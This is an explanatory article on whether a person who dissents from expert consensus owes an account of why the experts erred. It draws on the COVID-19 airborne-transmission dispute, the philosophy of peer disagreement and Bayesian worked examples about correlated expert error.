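# Must a dissenter explain why the experts are wrong?

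## What does it mean to demand a theory of expert error?

An error theory is an explanation of why a group of experts came to hold a false belief. People who reject what most specialists think often offer one: the specialists had a financial stake, or posed the question badly, or overlooked something. Critics of dissenters ask for one almost as often, since it seems odd that so many trained people should all get the same thing wrong. Philosophers, economists and bloggers have argued since the 2000s over whether a dissenter needs such an explanation, or can rely on good arguments about the disputed question alone. (In moral philosophy "error theory" names something else, the view that ordinary moral judgments are all false.)

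Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022) recount a case from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*. On March 28, 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) declared that the coronavirus was not airborne, except during certain medical procedures, and called it misinformation to say otherwise. According to the official account, the virus spread through large droplets that soon fell to the ground and through contaminated surfaces. Many scientists thought that people were also catching it by breathing in aerosols, particles that can be small enough to hang in the air for hours. One of these scientists might have explained the physics to a neighbour who knew neither physics nor infection control. The neighbour could have followed the argument, found it convincing, and still asked why the people in charge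 of infection control all believed the opposite.

By 2022, writers had offered several explanations for the experts' error. Some pointed to vested interests, others to the cost of better protective equipment and ventilation. Jimenez and colleagues, several of whom had argued for airborne spread in 2020, added that a conceptual error more than a century old had become dogma in public health. By then the WHO had changed its position, stating on its website in December 2021 that airborne transmission mattered at both short and long range. So the fullest reply to the neighbour came when the dispute was largely over. In March 2020 the scientist knew the physics and, at best, parts of the history. Whether the physics was enough depends on what the neighbour is entitled to ask for.

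### The terms

An expert consensus is a view held by a large majority of the people trained in and working on a question. Evolution is the standard example. The economist Scott Sumner, in Econlib's *How confident should you be* (2022), puts support for it among scientists at roughly 99 percent. But it can be unclear who counts as working on a question. Gregory Lewis, a researcher on catastrophic biological risks, discusses this difficulty in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), using the case of someone in the early 1940s who wonders whether an explosive many orders of magnitude stronger than any existing one will soon be built. Explosives specialists would probably have said no, and the physicists of the Manhattan Project yes. A person who sided with the physicists was either dissenting from the experts or following them, depending on which group counted as the experts on that question.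 The aerosol scientist of 2020 was in much the same position, as an expert from a different field.

Dissent means giving a claim a clearly different probability from the one the expert consensus supports. This is narrower than disagreement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) takes to include any difference in confidence. Suppose the specialists' agreement supports a probability of 0.1 that a virus spreads mainly through the air. Someone at 0.12 is hardly dissenting, but someone at 0.4 or 0.6 is. The person at 0.4 still thinks the experts are more likely right than wrong, so it would be strange to insist that they explain the experts' error. They could fairly be asked why they think an error is that likely.

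First-order reasons are evidence and arguments about the disputed question, such as a measurement of how long a particle of a given size stays aloft. Higher-order evidence is evidence about how reliably someone, oneself included, has judged the first-order reasons. A radiologist who learns that she read a scan after thirty hours without sleep has reason to look again, even though she has learned nothing new about the patient. The mere fact that the experts disagree with a dissenter is higher-order evidence about the dissenter, while a well-supported account of what misled the experts is higher-order evidence about the experts.

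An error theory assumes by definition that the experts are wrong, so a dissenter cannot offer it to a neutral listener as proof that they are. The causal claim within the theory can still sway the listener, for instance the claim that infection-control specialists had inherited a presumption against airborne spread and would have kept it through a good deal of contrary evidence. A person who still thought the WHO was right in 2020 could accept that claim.

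An epistemic peer is someone about as well informed as oneself and as likely to judge a question correctly, such as a sister who remembers a childhood holiday equally well. Most dissent from experts is disagreement with epistemic superiors, who are better placed than the dissenter to judge the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the factors that make one person better placed than another: ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent, distractions, biases, attentiveness and intellectual virtues. Many error theories claim that the experts, despite their advantages, do badly on one of these factors.

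The comparison also depends on when one makes it. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a person who is sure that the planet is warming considers Taylor equally likely to judge the matter correctly, and expects Taylor to agree. If Taylor turned out to deny the warming, though, this person would put the odds at 19 to 1 that the mistake was Taylor's. By contrast, Danny and Janice are two students who have often disagreed about answers in mathematics. Each has been right in 40 percent of those disagreements, and both have been wrong in the remaining 20 percent, so Danny has no reason to think he is more likely than Janice to be right the next time they disagree. Dissenters often see the experts as the first person sees Taylor. They respect the field in general, but expect it to be wrong if it disagrees with them on this particular claim. To ask for an error theory is to ask what entitles them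 to that expectation.

### Three versions of the demand

On the strictest version, nobody may reasonably dissent without a specific error theory, which identifies what misled these experts on this question. The aerosol scientist would have needed something like the history that Jimenez and colleagues wrote two years later.

Sumner's Econlib post comes close to demanding a theory of expert error. Sumner imagines reading an article against evolution whose objections he cannot answer, and concludes that he still should not accept it, because biologists presumably have reasons for rejecting it that he does not know. He disagrees with most economists about deposit insurance, which he would abolish, but only because he believes he understands why they favour it. Strictly, this is a demand to know the experts' reply and see what is wrong with it, which is different from knowing why they were persuaded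 by it. A dissenter can find the faulty step in the standard argument without knowing why a whole profession missed it, and someone else can know about the profession's bad incentives but be unable to find a faulty step.

A more lenient version accepts some general reason to suspect error. Robin Hanson, an economist who describes himself as a contrarian, writes in *Contrarian Excuses* that dissenters who want more than the usual credence should point to "strong outside indicators" that people like them tend to be right. In an email quoted in Luke Muehlhauser's *Is my view contrarian?*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, says he worries less about disagreeing with people who study a subject inside a system that seems clearly dysfunctional and has a bad track record. Neither Hanson nor Karnofsky asks the dissenter to explain what went wrong in the particular case.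 By this standard, a dissenter in 2020 might have needed only to observe that the specialists making the rules knew little about aerosol physics.

In the third version, an error theory is useful evidence, but a dissenter doesn't need one. Similarly, a prosecutor can win a conviction without proving a motive, though proving one helps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, holds roughly this view in *Living in an inadequate world*, a chapter of his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He thinks people can usually see that an institution is failing without an elaborate analysis of its incentives. In his view, the analysis mostly helps people who have talked themselves out of seeing the failure by assuming that someone would have fixed it by now.

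### Belief, action and persuasion

Each version of the demand can apply to what a person believes, what they do, or what others should accept on their word, and the right answer may differ between these cases.

Lewis distinguishes a person's credence (degree of belief) "by my lights" from their credence all things considered. Someone might have a credence of 0.8 based on the arguments alone, then settle on 0.6 after taking into account the views of everyone else who has examined them. Lewis thinks the first number is usually more helpful to share, because it lets others combine many separate judgments without counting any of them twice. A demand for an error theory would apply only to the second number, since a person can report how the arguments look to them without explaining why the experts are wrong.

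Unlike belief, action leaves no room for abstaining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a doctor, Laksha, whose colleagues agree that surgery and continued medication are too close to call. She can suspend judgment about which is better, but she still has to treat the patient, and delay is in effect a choice against surgery. Stakes matter as well as probabilities. A researcher who gives an unfashionable project one chance in ten of working, with a payoff fifty times its cost, can pursue it while agreeing with every colleague that it will probably fail, so she has no dissent to justify. Hanson argues similarly in Overcoming Bias' *Best Case Contrarians* that when the reward for success is large enough, most contrarian bids should fail, and the people who made them need not have misjudged anything.

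The stakes can also be a reason to defer. Lewis quotes Sumner as saying that he forms his views on economic models without regard to the consensus, because a profession learns from members who do so. But Sumner adds that "if we are made dictator," we should carry out the consensus policy. He would apparently hold himself to a higher standard before imposing a heterodox view on a country than before publishing it.

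The aerosol scientist could check the physics but the neighbour, an outsider, could not, so what was enough for the scientist might not be enough for the neighbour. Hanson's demand in *Contrarian Excuses* applies when a listener with limited attention faces many dissenters, most of them wrong, and wants to know what sets this one apart. Muehlhauser asks separately, and in this order, whether his view really is contrarian, when he has enough reason to think it correct, and what reason he can give others to take it seriously. One of the views he had in mind was that the long-term impact of artificial general intelligence would most likely be extremely bad. A survey of the hundred most-cited authors in AI suggested that they were less pessimistic. Muehlhauser doubted that they were the relevant experts, since his impression was that most of them had thought little about long-term impacts, but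 he conceded that the people who had thought about them had no special record of forecasting such things.

One can therefore consistently hold that a dissenter may believe on first-order reasons alone but still owes an error theory to anyone who cannot follow those reasons. Much of the disagreement over whether error theories are "required" is between people who have different items on this list in mind.

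### Kinds of error theory

An error theory of a consensus has to name something that pushed hundreds of specialists toward the same wrong answer. According to Econlib (2018), one of the most popular explanations of why one's intellectual opponents are wrong is that they are "stupid and evil". This explains a consensus poorly, because stupid people make different mistakes. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, estimates that about two thirds of his own struggles with bureaucracies ended at a single person who could have solved the problem without losing anything and chose not to. That may well be right about bureaucracies, but it explains only one bad decision at a time. The usual candidates for a cause that many experts share are of five kinds.

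The most common explanation for expert error is incentives. The experts' rewards depend on something other than being right, or on something other than the interests of the person they advise. Hanson's *Why Be Contrarian?* (Overcoming Bias, 2017) gives the example of highway signs. A driver with a map can often find a better route than the recommended exit, because the officials who place the signs are placating residents who want less through-traffic. The familiar complaint that a study is suspect because of who paid for it is also about incentives.

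A misleading framing, by contrast, can mislead even people with no stake in the answer. Randall, Ewing and colleagues (2021), in *How did we get here*, trace the official advice on respiratory infection to a set of linked assumptions: that transmission routes divide into "droplets" and "aerosols", that size alone separates them, that the boundary is 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), and that each route matters only within its own range of distances. They find that current science does not support linking these assumptions. A specialist who had learned to classify every particle as a droplet or an aerosol in this way would have had trouble even describing one that was larger than 5 micrometres but still floated.

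Sometimes the experts reason well from what they know but miss a consideration outside their field. Lewis mentions astronomers who dismissed space travel. They and the early rocket scientists agreed about the acceleration a spacecraft would need. The open question was whether anyone could build an engine to produce it, and the astronomers had no particular expertise in engines.

Who enters a field shapes its consensus before any research takes place. Most specialists in the philosophy of religion are theists, but a survey Muehlhauser cites found that 72.8 percent of philosophers overall were atheists and 14.6 percent theists. The specialists may know better arguments, but Muehlhauser prefers to explain their agreement by who enters the field. In his view, nonbelievers seldom spend a career on arguments about God's existence, and nearly all the believers who do were believers before they met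 the arguments.

Finally, a whole field can share a faulty method or assumption. Charles Chapin, a prominent American public health official, argued in 1910 that airborne transmission was most unlikely, partly in reaction to the old theory that bad air caused disease. According to Jimenez and colleagues, his view became accepted, and researchers who understood little about aerosols then misread their evidence under its influence. For about five decades, they thought airborne spread was negligible or minor for every major respiratory disease, until tuberculosis was shown in 1962 to travel through the air.

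These kinds overlap, and dissenters can offer several of them for the same consensus. Jimenez and colleagues regard their history as fully compatible with the explanations from cost and vested interest. This makes error theories awkward to argue about, because a critic can refute the story about incentives without showing that the experts were right. Even if a dissenter makes that story plausible, something else may have caused the error.

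### Where the demand comes from

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick is a source of this idea. A chapter of *The Methods of Ethics*, which Hurka (2014) examines closely, sets out four conditions that separate self-evident truths from mere opinions. The last is agreement among people competent to judge. Sidgwick put the point about disagreement more sharply in *Further on the criteria of truth and error*, an essay in a 2000 collection of his work. He argued that philosophers whose intuition conflicts with another person's must lose confidence in it unless they can "prove independently" that the other person is worse at seeing such truths.

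Philosophers began to study the subject seriously in the 2000s, when Richard Feldman, Adam Elga, David Christensen and others asked how far a person should move toward a peer who disagrees. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, reviewed results implying that honest truth-seekers who start from the same assumptions should not knowingly disagree. Econlib (2007) quoted Hanson's remark that each side in a controversy feels a need for "bias theories" to explain the other side, and that people are not critical enough of these theories.

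The demand took its present form in an exchange that ran from 2009 to 2017, mostly on blogs. Hanson wrote *Contrarian Excuses* after an argument with Yudkowsky, his former co-blogger. In 2017 Lewis defended a policy of giving one's own conviction no more weight than any one peer's. Yudkowsky, beginning with the chapter *Inadequacy and Modesty*, argued that an outsider who understands an institution's incentives can sometimes know better than the experts inside it. Hanson replied that November in *Why Be Contrarian?*, agreeing that institutions are often broken and that individuals can sometimes do better than official advice by acting for themselves. But he did not see why a reader could therefore expect to pick the right side when experts disagree with one another.

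## Why might a dissenter owe an explanation of the experts' mistake?

The case for demanding an explanation begins with an ordinary disagreement between two people, and Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics* contains an early version. Sidgwick assumes that truth is the same for every mind, so when two people's judgments conflict, "there must be error somewhere." If one of them has no more reason to suspect error in the other mind than in their own, comparing the two judgments should bring that person, at least for a while, to "a state of neutrality."

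Sidgwick expected a person in this position to alternate between belief and neutrality rather than stay in calm suspense. The person affirms the claim while thinking through the reasons for it, then becomes neutral again on comparing notes with someone who rejects it. An aerosol scientist in March 2020 might have found the physics convincing while working through it, then doubted it on rereading the official guidance. Sidgwick thought that experts depend on agreement too, accepting most of empirical science largely because they believe that other experts have seen the evidence and do not seriously disagree about it.

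The argument applies only if one has no more reason to suspect the other mind than one's own, so it does not apply to a dissenter who has more reason to suspect the other. One such reason would be the independent proof of the other person's inferior judgment that Sidgwick required in his later essay. That standard is strict, but Sidgwick did not ask for an account of the particular mistake, and such proof can be given without one, since one can prove that a witness is short-sighted without knowing what he mistook for a bear.

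### The restaurant bill

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, gives the example that most later writers start from. Five friends finish dinner and agree to add a 20 percent tip and split the total evenly. Two of them work out the shares in their heads. One becomes highly confident that each share is $43, and the other becomes highly confident that it is $45. They have done this many times and usually agree, and when they have disagreed, they have been right equally often. Tonight neither is unusually tired, they have drunk the same amount of wine, and each feels as sure as usual. Christensen thinks the friend who got $43 should now give the two figures roughly equal credence.

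Christensen argues that the first friend can't conclude that the other slipped by insisting that the sum does come to $43. If asked before the bill arrived, each friend would have said that, in a disagreement, they were equally likely to be wrong. Each would also have expected to have a convincing calculation in mind when they disagreed, so having one now gives them no new evidence. He compares the friends to two watches of the same make and age, with equally good records, that read 4:10 and 4:20. Nobody should trust one watch more because they are wearing it.

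Christensen draws two principles from such cases, which he calls rough. The first is that a person should assess the possible explanations of a disagreement without relying on their own reasoning about the disputed matter. The second is that, to the extent that their own error seems on that assessment to explain the disagreement as well as the other person's error does, they should move their belief toward the other person's.

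These principles make explanation central to disagreement, so they seem to support a demand for error theories. But the explanations Christensen has in mind identify only who made the mistake. If one friend had drunk most of the wine, the other could reasonably blame her for the discrepancy without knowing which step she got wrong.

### The independence principle

Christensen later stated the first principle more carefully in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011) and called it Independence. It applies when a person evaluates the credentials of someone who disagrees with them about a claim P, in order to decide whether, or how far, to change their own mind. They should do this in a way that "doesn't rely on the reasoning behind" their initial belief about P.

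The principle is meant to rule out a circular argument. Someone who believes P reasons that P is true, that anyone who denies it is therefore wrong, and that the denial is no reason to doubt P, however reliable the denier usually is. But someone who is mistaken about P can argue the same way. A layperson who habitually did so could dismiss any number of people he himself considers experts.

Dissenters may still use what they know about people. In Christensen's *Disagreement and Public Controversy*, a listener at a high-school music contest is convinced that Kirsten played significantly better than Aksel. The man in the next seat thinks the opposite, but he turns out to be Aksel's father. The listener can discount his opinion, because the belief that parents overrate their children does not depend on how anyone played that evening. Dissenters may also use facts about their own reasoning, such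 as having checked a sum on a calculator, as long as they do not rely on the answer itself.

Independence covers only how to judge the other person, so a further rule is needed for when to revise one's own belief. Christensen compares two. The first requires a person to revise their belief unless they have independent grounds for thinking themselves better informed or more likely to have reasoned well. The second requires revision only to the extent that they have independent grounds for thinking the other person just as well placed. He tests the rules on a man in an aluminium foil hat, who reports that Elvis appeared in his waffle and told him that only people in such hats can think straight. The man disputes almost everything one might use to assess him, so under the first rule he could undermine nearly all of one's beliefs. Under the second he undermines very little, because there are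 no independent grounds for trusting him.

Christensen prefers the second rule, and the choice affects what a dissenter owes. Under the first, a dissenter owes some reason to everyone who disagrees, cranks included. Under the second, the debt is only to people who have earned respect on other grounds. Specialists usually have. Even in philosophy, where no calculator settles old disputes, Christensen finds enough in his opponents' education, reading and skill in argument to take them as seriously as his allies. So the more lenient rule seldom helps someone who dissents from an expert consensus, unless the experts' credentials are themselves in dispute. (Some philosophers reject Independence altogether, because it seems to go wrong where a person's own reasoning is extremely secure.)

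### When the other person knows more

Lewis reaches a similar conclusion by bringing in an outsider. Adam and Beatrice are epistemic peers who disagree about whether a tree is an oak. They have told each other everything they think relevant, and Adam still gives it a probability of 0.8 and Beatrice 0.4. Oliver knows these two numbers and that Adam and Beatrice are peers, but nothing about the tree. Lewis thinks Oliver should say 0.6.

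We can check this by penalising a stated probability by the square of its distance from the right one. Suppose the true share of oaks among trees on which Adam and Beatrice disagree in this way is either 0.8 or 0.4, and Oliver has no reason to favour either figure. If he says 0.6, he is off by 0.2 either way, for a penalty of 0.04. If he sides with Adam, the penalty is zero half the time and 0.16 the other half, an average of 0.08, and the average is the same if he sides with Beatrice. Adam and Beatrice know everything Oliver knows about their reliability, so Lewis concludes that they should say 0.6 too.

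It seems odd that Adam, who has looked at the leaves, should end up with the same number as Oliver, who hasn't. Lewis replies that Adam's 0.8 already reflects his assessment of the leaves. If Adam lowered it to 0.6 and then raised it again because of their shape, he would be counting the leaves twice.

Taking the midpoint is not always right, even between peers. Christensen imagines someone who reaches 0.92 after allowing for his own fallibility, then learns that a peer who worked in much the same way reached 0.91. He should probably become more confident, since the peer's result is a sign that he made no mistake. Lewis's argument therefore supports only symmetry, meaning that Adam should not give his own number extra weight just because it is his.

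If Beatrice is a botanist, the symmetry is gone. Lewis says the two should then settle nearer her view, in proportion to her advantage. For example, if her opinion deserved nine times the weight of Adam's, a weighted average would put them both at 0.44. If the gap is large enough, Adam's opinion stops mattering. Lewis compares a layperson to a sundial and a specialist to an atomic clock. Someone who has read the clock learns practically nothing more from the sundial.

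Even a small difference in reliability can change what a person should do. Christensen describes a doctor who is 65 percent confident in one diagnosis and 35 percent confident in the only alternative, while a colleague's confidence is the reverse. If the doctor knows from long experience that her reasoning is slightly more reliable than his, Christensen thinks he should treat the patient for the diagnosis she favors, even though only his own reasoning seems persuasive to him. Christensen asks those who doubt this to consider what they would want as the patient.

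The number of people who disagree with the dissenter also matters. In a simple model of Lewis's, where peers' guesses scatter around the true value, the average of ten guesses has about a third of the error of a typical single guess, and the average of a hundred has about a tenth. In another version of Christensen's restaurant case, the diner who got $43 has 17 companions, all expert mental calculators, who all got $45. It would be grossly irrational for him to keep his full confidence in $43, even if $43 happened to be correct.

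This last case is close to the position of someone who dissents from a consensus. Peers who don't know which of them made the mistake should be neutral, but a layperson who disagrees with a body of specialists, and doesn't know who is mistaken, should move most of the way to the specialists' view. A dissenter therefore needs a reason that more than offsets the experts' advantages.

### What outsiders should make of contrarians

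In the remark that Econlib quoted, Hanson explains that each side in a controversy wants a theory of why the other side is biased, because observers who see reasonable people with good reasons on both sides will otherwise wonder why they should join either. Observers have a further reason to doubt contrarians, whose views are on average less accurate than standard ones. Hanson thinks honest contrarians should admit this in advance and accept that neutral outsiders will give most contrarian views a lower probability than the standard view, though perhaps one high enough to justify a closer look. He asks contrarians who want more credence than that to point to outside indicators.

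A made-up example shows why an indicator has to correlate with being right. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 contrarians are right. If all 1,000 can offer a certain defence, hearing it leaves the chance that a given contrarian is right at 5 percent. But suppose some feature, such as a record of successful predictions, belongs to 20 of the 50 who are right and 95 of the 950 who are wrong. An outsider who learns that a contrarian has this feature can raise their estimate to 20 in 115, or about 17 percent. That is still much too low for the outsider to agree with the contrarian, but it might be high enough to justify listening to the argument.

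Hanson lists four excuses that don't meet this standard. Contrarians say people laughed at Galileo too, which shows only that some contrarian views have turned out to be right. They say the standard experts are biased, but at least as many biases plausibly afflict contrarians, and feeling unbiased is no evidence of being unbiased. They say they have offered more detailed arguments than their critics, but advocates of a theory usually have. And they say few people who have studied their work disagree with it, but critics have less patience than supporters for reading all of it. When critics do read it, the contrarians can add more material or complain that these critics know too little mathematics or sociology.

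The last excuse sometimes has merit. Explosives specialists in the early 1940s, for example, were the wrong people to ask about an atomic bomb. But a contrarian who appeals to the qualified few should be able to identify them before learning what they think.

The second excuse is the most familiar kind of error theory. By Hanson's standard, then, a dissenter can explain the experts' error and still give outsiders no reason to listen. Outsiders need a comparison showing that the dissenter is less prone to error than the experts on this question.

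### Chesterton's fence

Another argument for the demand adapts a parable by the English writer G. K. Chesterton. *Taking a Fence Down*, from the Society of G.K. Chesterton, traces it to his 1929 book *The Thing*. A reformer finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to remove it. A more intelligent reformer tells him to come back when he can say what the fence is for. Chesterton points out that somebody put the fence there for a reason, so anyone who finds it entirely meaningless has probably overlooked something.

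Sumner applies the parable to beliefs in his Econlib post. People occasionally send him articles with a contrarian view of climate change. He writes that he would be much more impressed if they also explained why mainstream climatologists reject that view, and why the climatologists are wrong to do so. Lewis gives an example of a dissenter who lacks such an explanation. A student in an introductory economics class learns that a minimum wage makes employers dismiss workers whose labour is worth less than the minimum, and considers the matter settled. Yet a poll found 38 American economists fairly evenly divided on whether a minimum wage would reduce employment for low-skilled workers. The economists all know the introductory argument, so they probably also know something the student doesn't.

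Sumner asks for the experts' reasons, not an explanation of their error. The parable makes the two easy to confuse because a fence's purpose both explains why it was built and gives a reason to keep it. With a belief, how people came to hold it can differ from what justifies it. An aerosol scientist in 2020 could have learned the official case for droplet transmission in an afternoon, but working out how the profession had come to hold that view took much longer.

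Understanding the experts' reasons also leaves open whether they are right. Once Chesterton's reformer learns what the fence was for, he may decide that the purpose was bad or has lapsed, or he may leave the fence alone. An error theory, by contrast, presupposes that the experts are wrong. Chesterton warns against one crude error theory when he describes reformers who get over the difficulty "by assuming that all their fathers were fools" instead of finding out what the fence was for.

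A dissenter can fully meet Chesterton's requirement and still face the symmetry argument, since the experts may understand the dissenter's objection equally well and still reject it. But sometimes the experts don't understand it. Sumner recalls that economists at the University of Chicago in the late 1970s felt that, because they were the minority, they knew mainstream economics better than the mainstream knew theirs. If they were right, Sidgwick or Christensen could accept that advantage as a reason for confidence.

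### What kind of difference is enough?

All of these arguments require a dissenter to have more than seemingly correct reasoning to keep disagreeing with people who are better placed to judge. Chesterton's parable requires the dissenter to know the other side's reasons. The others require a difference between the dissenter and the experts that favours the dissenter and can be established without first assuming who is right. Many explanations of the experts' mistake would provide such a difference, but other things would too.

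Someone with better data or greater skill can dismiss another person's opinion without identifying a particular mistake. Better data is the simplest case. Christensen remembers eating bacon and eggs this morning, while a friend thinks it moderately likely that he had cereal. He can ignore her opinion without asking how she arrived at it. One could call "she wasn't there" an explanation of her error, but that is part of his evidence, and he doesn't have to research her motives. Greater skill works in the same way. If the companion who gets $45 is a child just learning arithmetic, an adult can stay with $43 without looking at the child's working.

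How much better a dissenter's evidence is limits how far they may dissent. Christensen supposes that two people have polled separate samples of comparable populations and found conflicting results. If one sample was a little larger, the person who took it has some reason to favour their own result, but should still move substantially toward the other.

Experts usually have more data and skill than a dissenter, and there are many of them. Someone who knows they are sober and serious may suspect that a single friend who disagrees is drunk or joking. Christensen, drawing on the philosopher Maja Spener, explains that this doesn't work against a whole field. Someone who agrees with nine professors and disagrees with ten would have to suppose that all ten opponents were drunk or joking and that the nine allies were not. The dissenter has to find a difference that sets the experts apart as a group.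 It could be a measurement that none of them has seen. It could be a skill that their training leaves out, which is roughly what an aerosol physicist could say about infection control. It could also be a bias that they share, which is what an error theory usually identifies.

Shared biases are the riskiest of these to rely on. Christensen imagines two people who disagree about whether raising the minimum wage helps the poor, while economists are evenly divided. The liberal reasons that economists are well paid and that low wages benefit well-paid people, so conservative economists deserve less weight. The conservative reasons that universities prefer to hire liberals, so liberal economists deserve less weight. Neither story assumes anything about the minimum wage, so both seem to respect Independence, yet each person has picked the one that favours their own side. Christensen adds that people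 tend to interpret evidence in favour of beliefs they care about, and so will overrate their grounds for discrediting opponents. He recommends giving opponents more credit than they first seem to deserve.

Having evidence the experts lack is a safer basis for dissent, but the advantage may not last. Lewis advises people with new evidence to forecast what the experts would think after seeing it, then publish it and find out. If the experts are persuaded, the dissenter now agrees with the consensus. If they aren't, everyone has the same evidence, and a dissenter with no special skill no longer has an independent reason to trust their own judgment over the experts'. The dissenter can still offer an error theory, arguing that something is wrong with the way these experts judge evidence. Appealing instead to the strength of the original argument would violate Independence.

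## How much does an error theory weaken the evidence of a consensus?

Suppose the specialists on a question agree on a claim, H. Their agreement, C, is evidence for H to the extent that C is more likely if H is true than if H is false. The likelihood ratio measures this as the probability of C given H divided by the probability of C given not-H. Someone who learns of the consensus should multiply their odds on H by this ratio. An error theory bears on the probability of C given not-H, because it describes how the experts could have come to agree on H even though H is false.

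### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. If H is true, the experts reach a consensus on it with probability 0.9. If H is false, it matters whether some distorting factor is at work in the field, such as a financial interest or a misleading framing. Without one, the experts would agree on H with probability only 0.05. With one, they would agree on it with probability 0.9, just as if it were true. Let e be the probability that such a factor is at work. Then

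P(C given not-H) = 0.05 × (1 − e) + 0.9 × e.

When e is 0, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.05, or 18. When e is 0.05, the denominator rises to 0.0925 and the ratio falls to about 9.7, so a one-in-twenty chance of distortion nearly halves the weight of the consensus.

If a dissenter began at even odds and has first-order reasons that favour not-H by 20 to 1, the odds that the experts are wrong are 20 divided by the likelihood ratio of the consensus.

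| Probability of a distorting factor (e) | Likelihood ratio of the consensus | Probability that the experts are wrong, given reasons of 20 to 1 | Reasons needed to be 90% sure that they are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 0.53 | 162 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 9.7 | 0.67 | 88 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.91 | 17 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 9 to 1 |

A better error theory makes the dissenter more confident by degrees, with no threshold at any value of e, and a dissenter with strong enough reasons can do without an error theory. Reasons as strong as 162 to 1 are hard to find in economics or medicine, but a carefully checked mathematical proof would far exceed that ratio.

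Even when e is 1, the ratio falls only to 1. A dissenter who is certain that the field is distorted can ignore the consensus, but still has no evidence against H, and without first-order reasons would be back at even odds. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, describe the same pattern, called explaining away, with a wet lawn. Either rain or a sprinkler could have wet it, so finding out that it rained makes it less likely that the sprinkler was on, but gives no evidence that the sprinkler is broken.

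Three assumptions in the example favour the dissenter. One is that the distorting factor makes the experts completely insensitive to the truth. Lewis points out that real distortions are often milder, as with drug companies, which have bad incentives but still do better when their drugs work. If the factor raised the chance of a false consensus only to 0.3, the consensus would favour H by 3 to 1 even if the factor were certain to be present.

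Another assumption is that the dissenter's own judgment is free of distortion. Suppose the 20 to 1 ratio came from thinking that the argument would certainly look convincing if H were false, but would have only a 5 percent chance of doing so if H were true. If there is also a 10 percent chance that the dissenter would have found it convincing regardless, the ratio shrinks to about 6.9 to 1. With e at 0.05, the probability that the experts are wrong then drops from 0.67 to 0.41.

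The example also treats the dissenter's argument and the consensus as separate pieces of evidence. If the experts have already studied and rejected the argument, their rejection is a reason to think it is weaker than it looks, so one can't simply multiply the two ratios.

### Where the probability of distortion comes from

Dissenters often raise e by coming up with a story about the experts' bias, but such a story is weak evidence because people can find one about almost any group. Suppose a dissenter who looks for a plausible story finds one 95 percent of the time when a distorting factor is present and 80 percent of the time when it is absent. Finding one then raises e from 0.05 to about 0.059. This lowers the likelihood ratio of the consensus from 9.7 to 9 and raises the probability that the experts are wrong from 0.67 to 0.69.

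A test that discriminates better would raise e far more. If evidence turns up half the time when the factor is present and only 2 percent of the time when it is absent, finding it raises e from 0.05 to about 0.57.

A dissenter can also go wrong by counting the same reasons twice. Anyone who concludes from first-order reasons that the experts are probably mistaken should also suspect that something misled them. In the example, with e starting at 0.05, the consensus and the 20-to-1 reasons together raise the probability of a distorting factor to about 0.34. That inference is sound, but the 0.67 in the table already includes it. If the dissenter put 0.34 into the formula as the new e, the probability that the experts are wrong would rise to 0.88 with no new evidence. Under Christensen's Independence principle, people should assess the experts without relying on the disputed reasoning, which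 guards against roughly this mistake.

Because e covers every distorting factor that could have produced the consensus, a general error theory is more probable than a specific one. "Something distorted the field's judgment" is true if the experts had bad incentives, but also if they had good incentives and a misleading framing. Suppose five possible factors each have an independent 4 percent chance of being at work. The chance that at least one is at work is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18 percent. If one of the factors is bad incentives and a critic completely refutes it, the chance falls only to about 15 percent. So a dissenter who relies entirely on one specific theory claims more than the argument requires. However, a specific theory predicts evidence that someone can look for, and finding that evidence can raise e much further than a vague suspicion can.

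### When experts err together

So far we have treated the experts in the example as a single group. Considering them one by one shows why some error theories weaken the evidence of their consensus much more than others.

Suppose twelve experts judge H independently, and each is right 80 percent of the time whether H is true or false. One expert's endorsement favours H by 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. Because the experts are independent, their ratios multiply, so twelve endorsements favour H by 4¹² to 1, or about 16.8 million to 1.

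Making each expert less reliable does little to weaken the evidence from a large consensus of this kind. If the experts were right only 55 percent of the time, barely better than chance, agreement among twelve would still favour H by 11 to 1, and agreement among a hundred by more than 500 million to 1. An error theory on which the experts are individually careless is therefore weak, provided they are careless in different ways.

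A common cause of error is much more damaging. Say there is a 5 percent chance that something makes all twelve endorse H whether or not it is true. If H is true, the probability that they all endorse it is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8¹², or about 0.115. If H is false, it is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2¹², barely more than 0.05. This cuts the likelihood ratio from 16.8 million to about 2.3. Even a one-in-a-million chance of such a cause would cut it to about 68,000.

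The drop is so large partly because twelve independent experts would rarely be unanimous. Even if H were true, all twelve would be right only 7 percent of the time. Their unanimity therefore suggests that something other than twelve separate judgments produced it. On the same assumptions, agreement among three experts would favour H by 9.3 to 1, making it stronger evidence than agreement among twelve.

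Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect in a model of police line-ups. They took error rates from an experiment in which witnesses picked out a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time, and estimated that witnesses would pick an innocent one about 13 percent of the time. They assumed that 1 percent of line-ups are biased, so that witnesses pick the suspect 90 percent of the time whether or not the suspect is guilty. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, the probability of guilt peaks at three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95 percent. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

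Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule in the Talmud, under which the Sanhedrin, a court that sat with 23 judges in most capital cases, acquitted a defendant if all the judges found him guilty. They grant that their model fits only roughly, since the judges talked to one another.

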